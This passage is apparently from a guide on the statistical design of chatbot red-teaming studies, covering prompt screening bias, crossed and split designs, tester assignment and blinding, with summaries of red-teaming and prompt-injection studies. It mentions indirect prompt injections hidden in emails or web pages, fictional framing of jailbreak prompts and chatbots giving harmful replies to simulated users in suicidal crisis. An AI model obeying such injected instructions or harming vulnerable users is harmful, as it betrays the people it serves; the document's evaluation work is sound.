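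Benchmark makers screen prompts for a related reason. A benchmark is of little help in choosing between models if they all score between 95% and 98%. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which describes an automated way to build tests for models that read both images and text, explicitly aims to separate models. Its selection program scores each sample on how well it separates models (a separation screen), how reliably it draws obviously harmful responses (a harm screen) and how much variety it adds, then picks the best samples one at a time. The paper calls the resulting set optimal, but it is optimal only by these three criteria, none of which measures whether the samples resemble the requests that real users or attackers send.

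*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with machine-written prompts, also treats a wide spread in models' scores as a merit. Its safety scores run from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The new prompts were harder on average than those of the original benchmark, and the scores of the more compliant models fell the most. So the gap between two models depends partly on the prompts and may differ on another test.

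Selecting prompts on the outcome is fine when a team is only searching for failures. A developer who has fixed a weakness should also retest the prompts that exposed it. Some attackers collect jailbreaks that have worked on other chatbots, and in a study of those attackers, such prompts are the target population. Selecting prompts this way is a problem when a team reports the result as each chatbot's failure rate on harmful requests in general.

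### What screening does when answers are fixed

As a simple example, suppose each chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, chatbots A and B each fail on 200, including 50 that both fail on. Both have a true ASR of 20%.

| Prompts the team keeps | Number kept | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Those that break A | 200 | 100% | 25% |
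| Those that break B | 200 | 25% | 100% |
| Those that break either | 350 | 57% | 57% |

Whichever chatbot the team pilots on, A or B, the other looks four times as safe, even though neither chatbot has changed. A larger pool of prompts would give the same misleading percentages with narrower confidence intervals.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the system under test, from transfer attacks, which the attacker develops on another system. Whether an attack is direct or transfer is one of the conditions that define an estimand. After a pilot on A, the study measures a direct attack on A and a transfer attack on B, so it is comparing two different quantities.

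Keeping the prompts that break either chatbot treats the two alike. The selection contains every failure of both, so the team divides each chatbot's 200 failures by 350 instead of 1,000. Both rates rise by a factor of about 2.9, so their ratio stays the same, but any gap between them in percentage points widens. If B failed on only 100 prompts, again with 50 in common, the true rates would be 20% and 10%. The team would keep 250 prompts and report 80% and 40%. A would still appear twice as vulnerable as B, but the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 40.

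A separation screen, which keeps only the prompts that break one chatbot but not the other, doesn't even preserve the ratio of their ASRs. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, A fails on 200 and B on 180, with 170 in common. The true ASRs are 20% and 18%. The screen keeps only 40 prompts, 30 that break A alone and 10 that break B alone. On those 40, A's ASR is 75% and B's is 25%.

Screening also distorts comparisons with a chatbot that was not in the pilot. Suppose chatbot C also fails on 200 of the 1,000 prompts, and its failures are unrelated to those of A and B. About 70 of them will fall among the 350 prompts that break A or B, which gives C an ASR of 20%. This matches its true rate, but A and B score 57% on the same prompts, so C looks far safer even though all three have the same true rate. For the ratios to hold, the pilot would have to include every chatbot in the comparison.

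But a pilot of that kind doesn't save any work. To find every prompt that breaks A or B, the team must run all 1,000 prompts on both chatbots. Those 2,000 runs already give the exact rates for the whole pool, so a main study on the 350 selected prompts can only make the results less accurate.

### When answers vary from one try to the next

Real chatbots' answers vary, so a prompt that works on A 20% of the time has a 20% chance of passing a pilot that tries it once. Passing doesn't change the prompt, so it will still work only 20% of the time afterwards. If all 1,000 prompts in a pool are like this, about 200 will pass by luck, and about 40 of those will succeed when the team runs them again.

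Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When people select things for an extreme result that is partly due to luck, a second measurement tends to be less extreme. A tester who sees 200 successes and then 40 might conclude that the company had patched its chatbot.

Most pools mix prompts that nearly always work with prompts that work now and then. How far the rate falls depends on the mixture, and the variances from the budget calculation are enough to work it out. A prompt with success probability *p* passes the pilot with probability *p*, and passes and then works again with probability *p*². Among the prompts that pass, the share that works again is therefore the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. With α for the chatbot's ASR on the pool, this comes to

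α + (variance between prompts)/α.

Among the prompts that fail the pilot, the share that works on a second try is

(variance within a prompt)/(1 − α).

In the earlier invented case, α was 30%, the variance between prompts was 0.14 and the variance within a prompt was 0.07. The formulas give a main-study rate of 77% for the prompts that passed the pilot and 10% for those that failed. If the team kept only the prompts that passed, it would see 100% in the pilot, by definition, and 77% in the main study, although the true rate for the pool is 30%. If all prompts were equally strong, the variance between them would be zero and the main study would give 30%, so screening would have no effect.

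The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that was not in the pilot. Its ASR on the selected prompts equals its ASR on the pool plus an extra term, which is the covariance of the two chatbots' success probabilities divided by the pilot chatbot's ASR on the pool. The covariance is large when the same prompts tend to work on both, so chatbots that resemble the pilot chatbot will look worse than those that don't.

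#### How a fair-looking screen can reverse a ranking

Keeping only the prompts that break at least one of the two chatbots preserves the ratio of their ASRs when answers are fixed, but may not preserve even their order when answers vary. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 prompts each have a 20% chance of working on A and a 10% chance on B. The other 100 never work on A but each have an 80% chance on B. Across the pool, the ASR is 18% for A and 17% for B.

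The team tries every prompt once on each chatbot and keeps those that succeed at least once. One of the 900 ordinary prompts passes with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, so about 252 of them get through. About 80 of the other 100 do. The team now has 332 prompts and runs them again:

A: 252 × 0.2 / 332 = 15%

B: (252 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.8) / 332 = 27%.

A was very slightly worse than B on the full pool, but B looks nearly twice as bad on the selected prompts, even though the team treated both chatbots identically throughout. This bias arises because A's weakness is spread thinly over many prompts, most of which failed in the pilot, while B's is concentrated in prompts that the pilot almost always found. The 100 special prompts made up 10% of the pool but 24% of the selection.

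The pilot answers would have kept A ahead of B. A had about 180 successes in the pilot and B about 170, so their rates on the 332 selected prompts would be 54% and 51%. Both rates are much too high, but their ratio is right because the selection includes every prompt that succeeded in the pilot. Someone who looked only at the pilot results would have no reason to expect the main study to reverse the order.

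Trying each prompt several times in the pilot helps only if the pass rule is strict. If one success in five tries is enough to pass, the best-of-*K* formula from the budget section applies, and a prompt that works 20% of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Even a prompt that works 5% of the time passes 23% of the time. If the rule requires at least three successes in five, the 20% prompt passes only 6% of the time, while a prompt that works 80% of the time passes 94% of the time. The stricter rule selects dependable attacks, which is useful for a demonstration, but it would distort the comparison in the example above even more because it removes nearly all of the weak but numerous prompts that made up A's failures.

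### Test sets built against particular models

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook's AI researchers paid crowdworkers to chat with a bot for 14 turns and try to provoke it into saying something offensive. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe as they went. They succeeded more often later in each conversation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the workers learning that particular bot's weaknesses.

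A test set made from such conversations therefore targets the bots the workers talked to. Xu and colleagues compared models on 180 conversations and, for this reason, drew them from attacks on several bots. Each model under test continued the same conversations, and three people judged the safety of each reply. Using several bots spreads the bias across them, much as the either-chatbot screen does, but the conversations still aren't a sample of what users normally write.

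Their results show how much the choice of conversations can matter. They compared a chatbot trained only on Reddit discussions with a version further trained on conversations written by crowdworkers. When the two continued ordinary crowdworker chats, an automatic classifier flagged 8.1% of the Reddit model's replies and 1.8% of the other's. On the 180 hostile conversations, there was no longer a clear difference: people judged 57% of the Reddit model's replies safe and 55% of the other's. Since a classifier scored one test and people scored the other, the conversations may not account for all of the change.

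The system that scored highest on the hostile set, at 94% safe, had a safety filter trained on other conversations collected in the same way. A similar system whose filter lacked that training scored 87%. Xu and colleagues reasonably argue that such training is valuable, because real users will attack chatbots too. In a product comparison, though, the seven-point difference could partly reflect the filter's familiarity with this style of attack.

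#### Filtering by one model's mistakes

The most systematic evidence comes from outside safety research. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four standard tests of language understanding and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. They trained many simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions, discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this on the rest. They used each of 18 models as the filter, then scored all 18 on each filtered test.

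Every filter made the tests harder, and stronger filters generally made them harder still. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, which was only slightly better than guessing.

The rankings changed as well. When the filter and the model being scored came from the same pretrained model, the scored model usually dropped several places, and it never rose. These real data show the same effect as the fixed-answer example, where the pilot chatbot came out worst. The order of the other models also shifted from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this shifting is noise, because all the scores on the hardest sets fell within about ten points of each other, so a few questions could change a model's rank.

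They also found that, in two of the tests, where five people had labelled each question, the questions left after filtering were the ones these people disagreed about most. A harm screen is likely to do something similar, because requests on the border of the rules are more likely to get an answer, and judges are more likely to disagree about whether that answer is harmful. The ranking of the chatbots may then depend on the most disputed prompts in the pool.

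Phang and colleagues found weaker signs of the same bias in tests where people had written questions to fool a particular model. On two rounds of one such test, most models did no better than guessing, but the targeted model did markedly worse than guessing. They drew no firm conclusion from this part because they had only two such tests and few target models. The size of the effect won't carry over to red teaming, since their models were much smaller than today's chatbots and answered questions that had correct answers. The mechanism should still apply, because it depends only on using one model's results to choose the material.

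*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests the safety of language models in Japanese medical conversations, checked for this bias in its own questions. It used models from five families to filter the questions, then compared 15 models from those families with three from other families. Claude and GPT models averaged 8.81 and 8.75, compared with 6.17 for the outside models, but the other three families used for filtering showed no such advantage. The paper concludes that Claude and GPT scored well because they are safer, which other tests also suggest.

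That is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether it is true. Filtering might favour some model families more than others, and three outside models are a small control group. A more direct check would be to score the same models on a random sample of the questions drawn before filtering. If Claude's lead were just as large on that sample, the filter could not have produced it.

### Failures that an older model would have missed

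A team may want to pilot prompts on an older or cheaper version of a chatbot so that it can use the newer versions for the main study. A medical red-teaming exercise provides data on the possible drawbacks. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and engineers wrote 376 prompts of the kind a doctor might use, many of them designed to expose errors. The researchers ran each prompt on four versions of ChatGPT. At least two medically trained reviewers read every answer and marked it inappropriate if it was unsafe, breached privacy, contained false information or showed bias.

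| Version | Inappropriate answers out of 376 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.0 | 62 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.0 with internet access | 67 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 20.5% |

Every version answered appropriately on 198 of the 376 prompts, and none did on 12. Another 81 prompts got an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from at least one later version. The abstract reports that 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in updated models, but 21.5% is 81 out of all 376 prompts. GPT-3.5 answered 279 prompts appropriately, and 81 is 29% of those.

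If Chang and colleagues had piloted their prompts on GPT-3.5 and kept only those that produced an inappropriate answer, they would have kept 97 prompts and lost 81 (46%) of the 178 that failed on at least one version. Screening would also have made the newer versions look much better relative to GPT-3.5. On the full set, 26% of GPT-3.5's answers were inappropriate, compared with 18% for the three later versions combined. On the kept prompts, GPT-3.5's rate would have been 100%. The later versions gave 206 inappropriate answers in all, at least 81 of them to prompts that would have been discarded, so at most 125 of their 291 answers to the kept prompts, or 43%, could have been inappropriate.

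Chang and colleagues take the 81 prompts as a sign that updated models need renewed testing before use. That advice is sound, but 81 is not a reliable count of the prompts that the updates made worse. Each version answered each prompt only once, and a prompt that fails one time in five will often get a good answer from GPT-3.5 and a bad one from a later version even if nothing has changed. If every answer had independently had a 20% chance of being inappropriate, about 147 prompts would be expected to show this pattern. The actual count is lower because some prompts are much harder than others. Under the same 20% assumption, fewer than one prompt would be expected to fail on all four versions, but 12 did. Running each prompt several times on each version would show how many of the 81 reflect a lasting change.

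If a team discards a prompt after a pilot because GPT-3.5 handled it well, the team never finds out how the newer versions would have answered it. This is true whether GPT-3.5 did well through skill or luck.

### Piloting outside the comparison

The simplest precaution is to pilot on a chatbot that the study won't compare. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to build it. In the fixed-answer example, suppose the team pilots on an outside chatbot that also fails on 200 prompts, and that A and B each fail on 50 of those. Both then have an ASR of 25% on the selection, so neither has an advantage.

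This depends on the outside chatbot being equally related to the others. If it shares 150 failures with A and only 50 with B, the rates are 75% and 25%. This could happen if the outside chatbot is an older product from A's developer, or a small company's app built on A's model. Piloting on several outside chatbots from different companies reduces the risk. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several models in a similar way, but warn that it costs much more and would still select the questions that people disagree about. The selected prompts will also still overstate the failure rates for the whole pool.

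The team should also collect fresh answers in the main study. If it pilots the prompts on A and reuses the successful answers, A starts with an ASR of 100% and the other chatbots do not. In the earlier case with varying answers, new runs would lower A's ASR to 77%, which is still above the true 30% because the prompts were selected for succeeding on A.

Pilot answers from a random sample of prompts are worth keeping because they also give an unbiased estimate of the pilot chatbot's ASR on the pool, provided the team fixed its judging rules beforehand and counts all the answers. Reporting only the successes would make the estimate misleading.

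### Testing some of the rejected prompts

Piloting prompts on a chatbot outside the comparison and collecting fresh answers for the main test can make the comparison fairer. The team still has to test some of the discarded prompts to learn how they would have performed.

Suppose a team pilots 400 prompts on an outside chatbot and 100 pass. In the main study it tests all 100 on chatbot A, along with 60 of the 300 rejected prompts, drawn at random. A fails on 50 of the passes (50%) and on three of the rejects (5%). The passes are a quarter of the pool and the rejects three quarters, so the estimated ASR for the pool is

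0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5% = 16.25%.

Stratified samples are weighted this way, and here the pilot result is the stratum. A team that looked only at the prompts that passed the pilot would have reported 50%, and one that pooled all the runs would have reported 33% (53 successes in 160 runs).

Each reject in the sample represents five in the pool, so one more success among them would raise the estimate by 1.25 points. It is therefore often better to test more rejects than passes, although testers may find it frustrating to spend most of their time on prompts that look useless. If the success rates are about 50% for passes and 5% for rejects, splitting 160 tests into roughly 70 passes and 90 rejects gives the most precise estimate.

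Including the rejected prompts can also change which chatbot looks safer. Suppose chatbot B fails on 40% of the passes and 15% of the rejects. B looks safer than A on the passes, where A fails on 50%. But B's failure rate for the whole pool is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 15%, or 21.25%, which is five points higher than A's. In this case, the outside chatbot's results predicted well which prompts would work on A but predicted poorly for B.

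Even if none of the 60 sampled rejects works, some of the others might. The 95% Wilson interval for the rejects' success rate would still extend to about 6%. Since rejects make up three quarters of the pool, they could add up to about 4.5 percentage points to the overall ASR.

#### Whether the pilot is worth its runs

In the example with 400 prompts, testing 100 that passed the pilot and 60 that failed it gives an estimate of 16.25%, with a standard error of about 2.6 points for similar prompts in general. A plain random sample of 160 prompts, with no pilot, would give a standard error of 2.9 points. The improvement is small given that the pilot took 400 extra runs.

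If the hypothetical team with 500 runs and five chatbots uses 150 runs to pilot a random 150 of its prompts on an outside chatbot, it has 350 left, or 70 for each of the five. With the same pass rate and success rates as in the example, and the 70 divided equally between passes and rejects, the standard error for one chatbot would be about 3.8 points. Without a pilot, the team could run 100 random prompts per chatbot and get a standard error of 3.7 points, so the pilot would not improve precision. Both figures treat the prompts as unrelated.

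A harm screen is worthwhile when pilot runs are much cheaper than main-study runs, for instance when the pilot uses an API and automatic scoring but the main study needs people to type into websites and read long conversations. It also helps more when failures are rare and the outside chatbot is good at predicting which prompts cause them. If neither holds, the team should limit its pilot to the run check and the content check and spend the rest of its budget on a random sample.

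### Piloting before or after the random draw

A team that screens its prompts can pilot the whole pool and then draw at random from those that pass, or it can draw at random first and pilot only the prompts it has drawn. Suppose the team wants 100 passing prompts from a pool of 600, a quarter of which would pass. Piloting first takes 600 runs and yields about 150 passes, from which the team draws 100. Drawing first means piloting prompts in shuffled order until 100 have passed, which takes about 400 runs.

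Under the same pass rule, a team gets a random sample of the passing prompts whether it pilots the whole pool before drawing or draws at random and then pilots only the drawn prompts. Drawing first means piloting fewer prompts whenever the team needs only some of the passes. Piloting first gives the exact number of prompts in the pool that pass, while drawing first gives an estimate, which is usually good enough for the weights.

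Whether the harm screen comes before or after the random draw, the final 100 prompts represent only the quarter of the pool that passed the screen. "We selected 100 prompts at random" is true in either case, but it can easily mislead readers about what the sample represents. Reporting how many prompts each step removed lets readers see how narrow the claim is. If the team also keeps the rejected prompts and their place in the draw, it can sample them later.

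Screening only some versions of a prompt creates another bias, which drawing at random from the remaining prompts does not remove. Suppose a team has 200 base prompts, each in a plain version and a fictional-story version. On the chatbot it is testing, each version works for 60 base prompts, including 30 for which both work, so the success rate is 30% with either framing. The team pilots only the story versions on that chatbot, keeps the 60 base prompts whose story versions work, and draws 20 of these at random to test in both versions. If the chatbot always answers a given prompt the same way, all the story versions will succeed, but only about half the plain versions will. The team would report that fictional framing doubles the success rate, although the pilot created the entire difference. To compare framings, the team should screen neither version, or keep a base prompt whenever either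 version works and also test some of the rejected prompts.

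## Assigning prompts, testers and test times to chatbots

After drawing its prompts, a team has to decide which chatbots get each one, who sends it and when. Poor choices can double the number of runs needed to detect a difference between two chatbots. They can also make a difference between testers or days look like a difference between chatbots.

### Crossed and split designs

Suppose a team has 100 runs for each of two chatbots and finds ASRs of 40% for chatbot A and 30% for chatbot B (invented figures). Whether the chatbots got separate prompts (split) or the same 100 (crossed), the standard errors of the two ASRs are 4.9 and 4.6 points, but the standard error of the gap between them depends on the design. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

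SE of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two chatbots' outcomes on the same prompt. With separate prompts there is no such correlation, and the standard error of the gap is 6.7 points. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5, it is 4.7 points. The 10-point gap is then statistically significant at the 5% level in the crossed design but not in the split one. To reach 4.7 points with separate prompts, the team would need about 200 prompts per chatbot, or twice as many runs.

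A correlation of 0.5 means that about 23 of the 100 shared prompts break both chatbots, 53 break neither, 17 break only A and 7 break only B. Drawing many easy prompts has little effect on the gap between the chatbots, because an easy prompt usually breaks both. In the split design, one chatbot may get more of the easy prompts by luck.

Miller points out that the correlation comes only from prompts being easy or hard for both chatbots, since the luck of a single try on one has nothing to do with the luck on the other. That limits how large it can be. In the earlier invented case, two thirds of each chatbot's variance lay between prompts, so the correlation could not exceed 0.67 even if both chatbots found exactly the same prompts hard. If they fail on unrelated prompts, the correlation is zero and sharing prompts gains nothing. Miller expects it to be positive even for unrelated models. (His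 worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but the figures he starts from give a half.)

A split design is still better for some purposes. It is more likely to cover rare kinds of request. If six of the invented team's 600 prompts concern one such kind, a shared draw of 100 will miss all six about one time in three, while 500 prompts split among five chatbots will almost certainly include some. A split design also gives a more precise estimate of how vulnerable chatbots are on average, which a regulator might want to know. In the two-chatbot example, the average of the two ASRs has a standard error of 3.4 points with separate prompts and 4.1 with shared ones.

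Coverage matters most when people run long conversations by hand. If testers have time for only 50 conversations across five chatbots, a crossed design can use ten scripts and a split design can use 50. The crossed design would probably still measure the differences between chatbots more precisely, but ten scripts could easily leave out whole categories of harm.

A team that splits its prompts among chatbots should assign them at random within each category, so that every chatbot gets the same mix of categories. In the earlier stratified sample, the success rates were 10% for fraud, 20% for weapons and 50% for self-harm. If two chatbots both had those rates, assigning prompts within categories would reduce the variance of the measured difference between them by about 13%. Giving both chatbots the same prompts can reduce it much more.

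### Four models, two languages and the same prompts

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used a fully crossed design. They wrote up 363 attack scenarios, each in a text-only version and one with an image, and had people translate them from US English into Mexican Spanish. They sent every version in both languages to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni through their APIs, which produced 5,808 responses (363 scenarios × 2 formats × 2 languages × 4 models). Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

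| Model | ASR in English | ASR in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Every model was tested in both languages, so the table can show that Pixtral was the most vulnerable in English and Qwen in Spanish. An incomplete assignment could have badly misled readers. For example, if English speakers had tested only GPT-5 and Spanish speakers only Claude, GPT-5 would have looked clearly more vulnerable, at 18.1% against 11.4%, even though the two models were equally vulnerable in Spanish.

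Ford and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt affected the outcome more than the choice of model. In their statistical model of attack success, the standard deviation across prompts was 1.74 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation easier than average had nearly six times the odds of succeeding. Because prompts varied this much, giving each model a separate set would have added a lot of noise to the comparison.

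Different people rated the English and Spanish responses, which weakens the comparison between languages. A stricter Spanish panel could have raised all four Spanish ASRs, but Ford and colleagues argue that it could not easily have raised Qwen's while lowering Pixtral's. Their translations were also direct, so some of the wording may have been less persuasive in Spanish, which they accept could explain part of the change.

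The nine ratings reduce the effect of any one rater's opinion, but each prompt version produced only one response per model and language. The statistical model accounts for differences between prompts and between raters, but not for nine people having read the same response, so its intervals are probably too narrow. If we count each response once and assume a correlation of 0.5, the 3.6-point gap between Qwen and Pixtral in Spanish has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. It is therefore fairly likely that Qwen was more vulnerable in Spanish. The evidence that language matters is much stronger, since Pixtral went from 19 points worse than Qwen to slightly better.

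### Sending each prompt to some of the chatbots

A *balanced incomplete block design* is a compromise between crossing and splitting. Each prompt goes to only some of the chatbots, and every pair of chatbots shares the same number of prompts. With seven chatbots, A to G, a team can divide its prompts into seven groups and send each group to three chatbots:

| Group of prompts | Chatbots that receive it |
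|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | E, F, A |
| 6 | F, G, B |
| 7 | G, A, C |

Every pair of chatbots appears together in exactly one group. If the team has 70 prompts, ten per group, it needs 210 runs instead of the 490 needed to run every prompt on every chatbot. Each chatbot gets 30 prompts and shares ten with each of the others. A computer should randomly assign the prompts to groups and the labels A, B and so on to chatbots.

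Balance is possible only for certain numbers. With *v* chatbots, *k* of them in each group, *r* groups for each chatbot and λ groups for each pair, the design has to satisfy

λ(*v* − 1) = *r*(*k* − 1).

Both sides of the equation count how many times one chatbot is grouped with another, and here both equal six. Five chatbots in groups of three require all ten possible groups. The invented team could assign 16 prompts to each group, for a total of 160 prompts and 480 runs. Each chatbot would get 96 prompts, and each pair would share 48.

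Incomplete blocks make the gaps somewhat less precise than full crossing with the same number of runs. For seven chatbots and 210 runs, with outcomes about as variable as in the two-chatbot example and the same correlation, the standard errors are:

| Design | Prompts | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, each sent to all seven chatbots | 30 | 8.7 points |
| 70 prompts, each sent to three chatbots | 70 | 9.5 points |
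| 210 prompts, each sent to one chatbot | 210 | 12.2 points |

The 9.5 points require an analysis that adjusts for prompt difficulty. Subtracting one chatbot's ASR from another's gives 11.2 points. The design is therefore most useful when full crossing is impossible, for instance when a tester has time for only three products. It also suits a team that wants to cover more prompts and can accept a small loss of precision.

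Singapore's 2024 red-teaming challenge gave each of nine countries three of its four models, but the assignment was neither random nor balanced. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, explains that the organisers chose models by how well they supported each country's language. They wanted to learn about cultural bias across the region, and testing a model in a language it doesn't support would have wasted the participants' time. But ranking the four models on these results would mix differences in the models' behaviour with differences in the languages and testers each was tested with.

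### Testers who adapt to the replies

A tester who rewrites a request after a refusal is no longer using a fixed prompt. The new message depends on the chatbot's answer, so two testers who start identically on different chatbots will soon send different messages. The team can't randomise those later messages, but it can randomise which chatbot and starting goal each tester gets. Each session then counts as one result, however many messages the tester sends.

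The analysis should include every session that the team assigned, even those that ended early. If chatbot A refuses so firmly that most testers give up early, only the most promising attacks on A will reach a tenth message. If the team then compares only sessions that got that far, the attack success rate on A will look high because the comparison leaves out the sessions in which A's refusals made testers give up.

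Testers also learn. Someone who has found a way to get phishing help from one chatbot will try the same approach on the next, which then faces a better-prepared attacker. The following plan for three testers, three chatbots and three goals prevents anyone from pursuing the same goal twice:

| Tester | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot A, goal 1 | Chatbot B, goal 2 | Chatbot C, goal 3 |
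| 2 | Chatbot B, goal 3 | Chatbot C, goal 1 | Chatbot A, goal 2 |
| 3 | Chatbot C, goal 2 | Chatbot A, goal 3 | Chatbot B, goal 1 |

Each tester uses each chatbot once and attempts each goal once, and each chatbot is tested once on each goal and once in each position in the order. General differences in skill between testers therefore cancel out when the chatbots are compared, as does ordinary improvement with practice. But testers who move on from A always go to B next, so anything they learn on A could raise or lower B's results. Adding three testers who work through the same rows in reverse would fix this. Nine or 18 sessions are far too few to compare chatbots, so a real study would repeat the plan with new testers and goals.

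#### Simulated users in crisis

To compare companion apps with general-purpose chatbots, Liao and colleagues used a language model as the adaptive tester. It played six personas, such as a 13-year-old girl and a 68-year-old widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis, the first with suicidal thoughts and the second with a plan. They tested eight configurations: three Character.AI characters, Replika, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They randomly kept ten completed conversations for each combination of persona, stage and configuration, which gives 6 × 2 × 8 × 10 = 960 trials of 20 turns each.

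The configurations start from the same situations, but the simulated user's messages differ because they respond to what each chatbot writes. If a chatbot calms the user down, its later turns become easier. That is a legitimate part of its performance, since real users also respond to what a chatbot writes.

Each combination should have the same number of trials because the stage affects chatbots differently. Liao and colleagues report that the share of Grok conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour rose from 65% at the first stage to 100% at the second, while GPT-5.5's share fell from 23% to 10%. Over both stages, Grok's share was 82.5%, somewhat worse than Replika's 76.7%. If three quarters of Grok's trials had come from the first stage, its share would have been about 74%, and it would have looked better than Replika.

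Choosing at random among completed conversations doesn't remove any bias in which conversations are completed. If an app ends a conversation to protect the user, and the team replaces it with one that ran to 20 turns, the results don't count the app's intervention. At least one interrupted conversation stayed in the dataset. In it, a Character.AI filter intervened at turn 18, and the harmful replies resumed at turn 19. A team should report how many interrupted conversations it replaced.

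The trials cover only six personas, but the companion apps averaged more harmful behaviours than the general-purpose chatbots in all 12 combinations of persona and stage.

### How competitions assign models

Public red-teaming events have many testers but usually less control over what they do. *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the telecoms industry body GSMA, describes a rotation in which 20 to 30 participants work on one model for 25 minutes and then move to the next, until everyone has tested every model. This gives each model equally skilled testers and equal time, but it balances the effect of practice only if different groups start on different models. Participants also choose their own tasks within a category, so they may attempt easier tasks on one model than on another. This matters less for GSMA, which ranks the participants, than for someone ranking the models.

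Other events let participants choose which models to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The organisers gave the models different false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so each participant's default model was effectively random. Participants could switch models freely after that.

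Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. They still attribute the differences mainly to the models, partly because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

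A similar number of attackers doesn't guarantee similar attacks. Suppose that, on each of two models, skilled testers succeed in 10% of attempts and novices in 1%. If skilled testers make 60% of the attempts on one model and 20% on the other, the ASRs will be 6.4% and 2.8%, even though the models are equally vulnerable. Prizes can also affect which models testers attack. In an earlier challenge, Gray Swan, the company behind both events, rewarded people for being the first to break a particular model on a particular task, which draws ambitious testers towards combinations that nobody has yet broken.

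The models in the later competition didn't all face the same tasks either. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves. Three models couldn't process images, so participants attacked them in 29 scenarios instead of 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest ASR, 16.2%, in the omitted scenarios, in which the agent operates a computer screen. Without them, it would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

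Dziemian and colleagues also ran what amounts to a crossed test, replaying 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model and leaving out the image-based ones where necessary. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the worst, at 45% against 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. The replayed set slightly favours robust models, because it contains up to nine attacks per scenario that had already worked on each model. Attacks that had worked on a very vulnerable model could make up as much as 14% of the set, while those that had worked on Opus 4.5 made up less than 2%. This difference can't explain the gap of more than 40 points between Opus 4.5 and these three models. The evidence for Opus 4.5's lead is therefore strong, although the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, its developer, and of several competitors.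 The order of the weakest models is much less certain.

How organisers recruit testers affects whom the results apply to. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise that enrolled 457 members of the public, followed by a second one whose testers came from the 30 highest scorers. The second group is well suited to testing what capable attackers can do, but its success rates wouldn't apply to ordinary users.

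### Order, day and account

With fixed prompts, the team can also randomise when each run takes place. Suppose it spreads its 500 runs over five days. If it shuffles all 500 and does the first 100 on the first day, chatbot A will get 20 of those runs on average, but anywhere from 13 to 27 in about 95% of shuffles. An unusual day, such as one with overloaded servers, would then affect some chatbots more than others.

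A better plan is to divide the 100 prompts at random into five sets of 20 and run one set on all five chatbots each day, in shuffled order. If a company updates chatbot B after the third day, the team can still compare the old version with the other chatbots on 60 prompts and the new version on 40. Ford and colleagues went further and sent each prompt to all four models at the same time, which is easy through APIs but difficult on websites.

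The team can randomly choose which of its accounts on a chatbot receives each prompt, but it can't randomise accounts across chatbots, because a ChatGPT account works only on ChatGPT. It should also shuffle the prompt order separately for each chatbot. If all five chatbots got the prompts in the same order, the last prompt would always go to an account with a long history of attacks, and any effect of memory would look like an effect of that prompt.

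When testers only copy fixed prompts into websites, the same person should enter a given prompt into every chatbot. That person's habits, such as trying again after an error message, then affect all the chatbots alike. Testers who adapt their prompts to a chatbot's replies should not do this, because they would carry what they had learned from one chatbot to the next.

### Hiding the chatbot's identity

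A scorer who expects Claude to be safe may give it the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Kennedy and colleagues cite insufficient blinding as a common criticism of red teaming inside AI companies. Ford and colleagues hid the model's name and the type of prompt from their raters. A team can hide the chatbot's identity by replacing product names in the transcripts with a neutral label, removing logos and converting all the text to one format. It should leave everything else unchanged, because a warning or a crisis line may affect the score.

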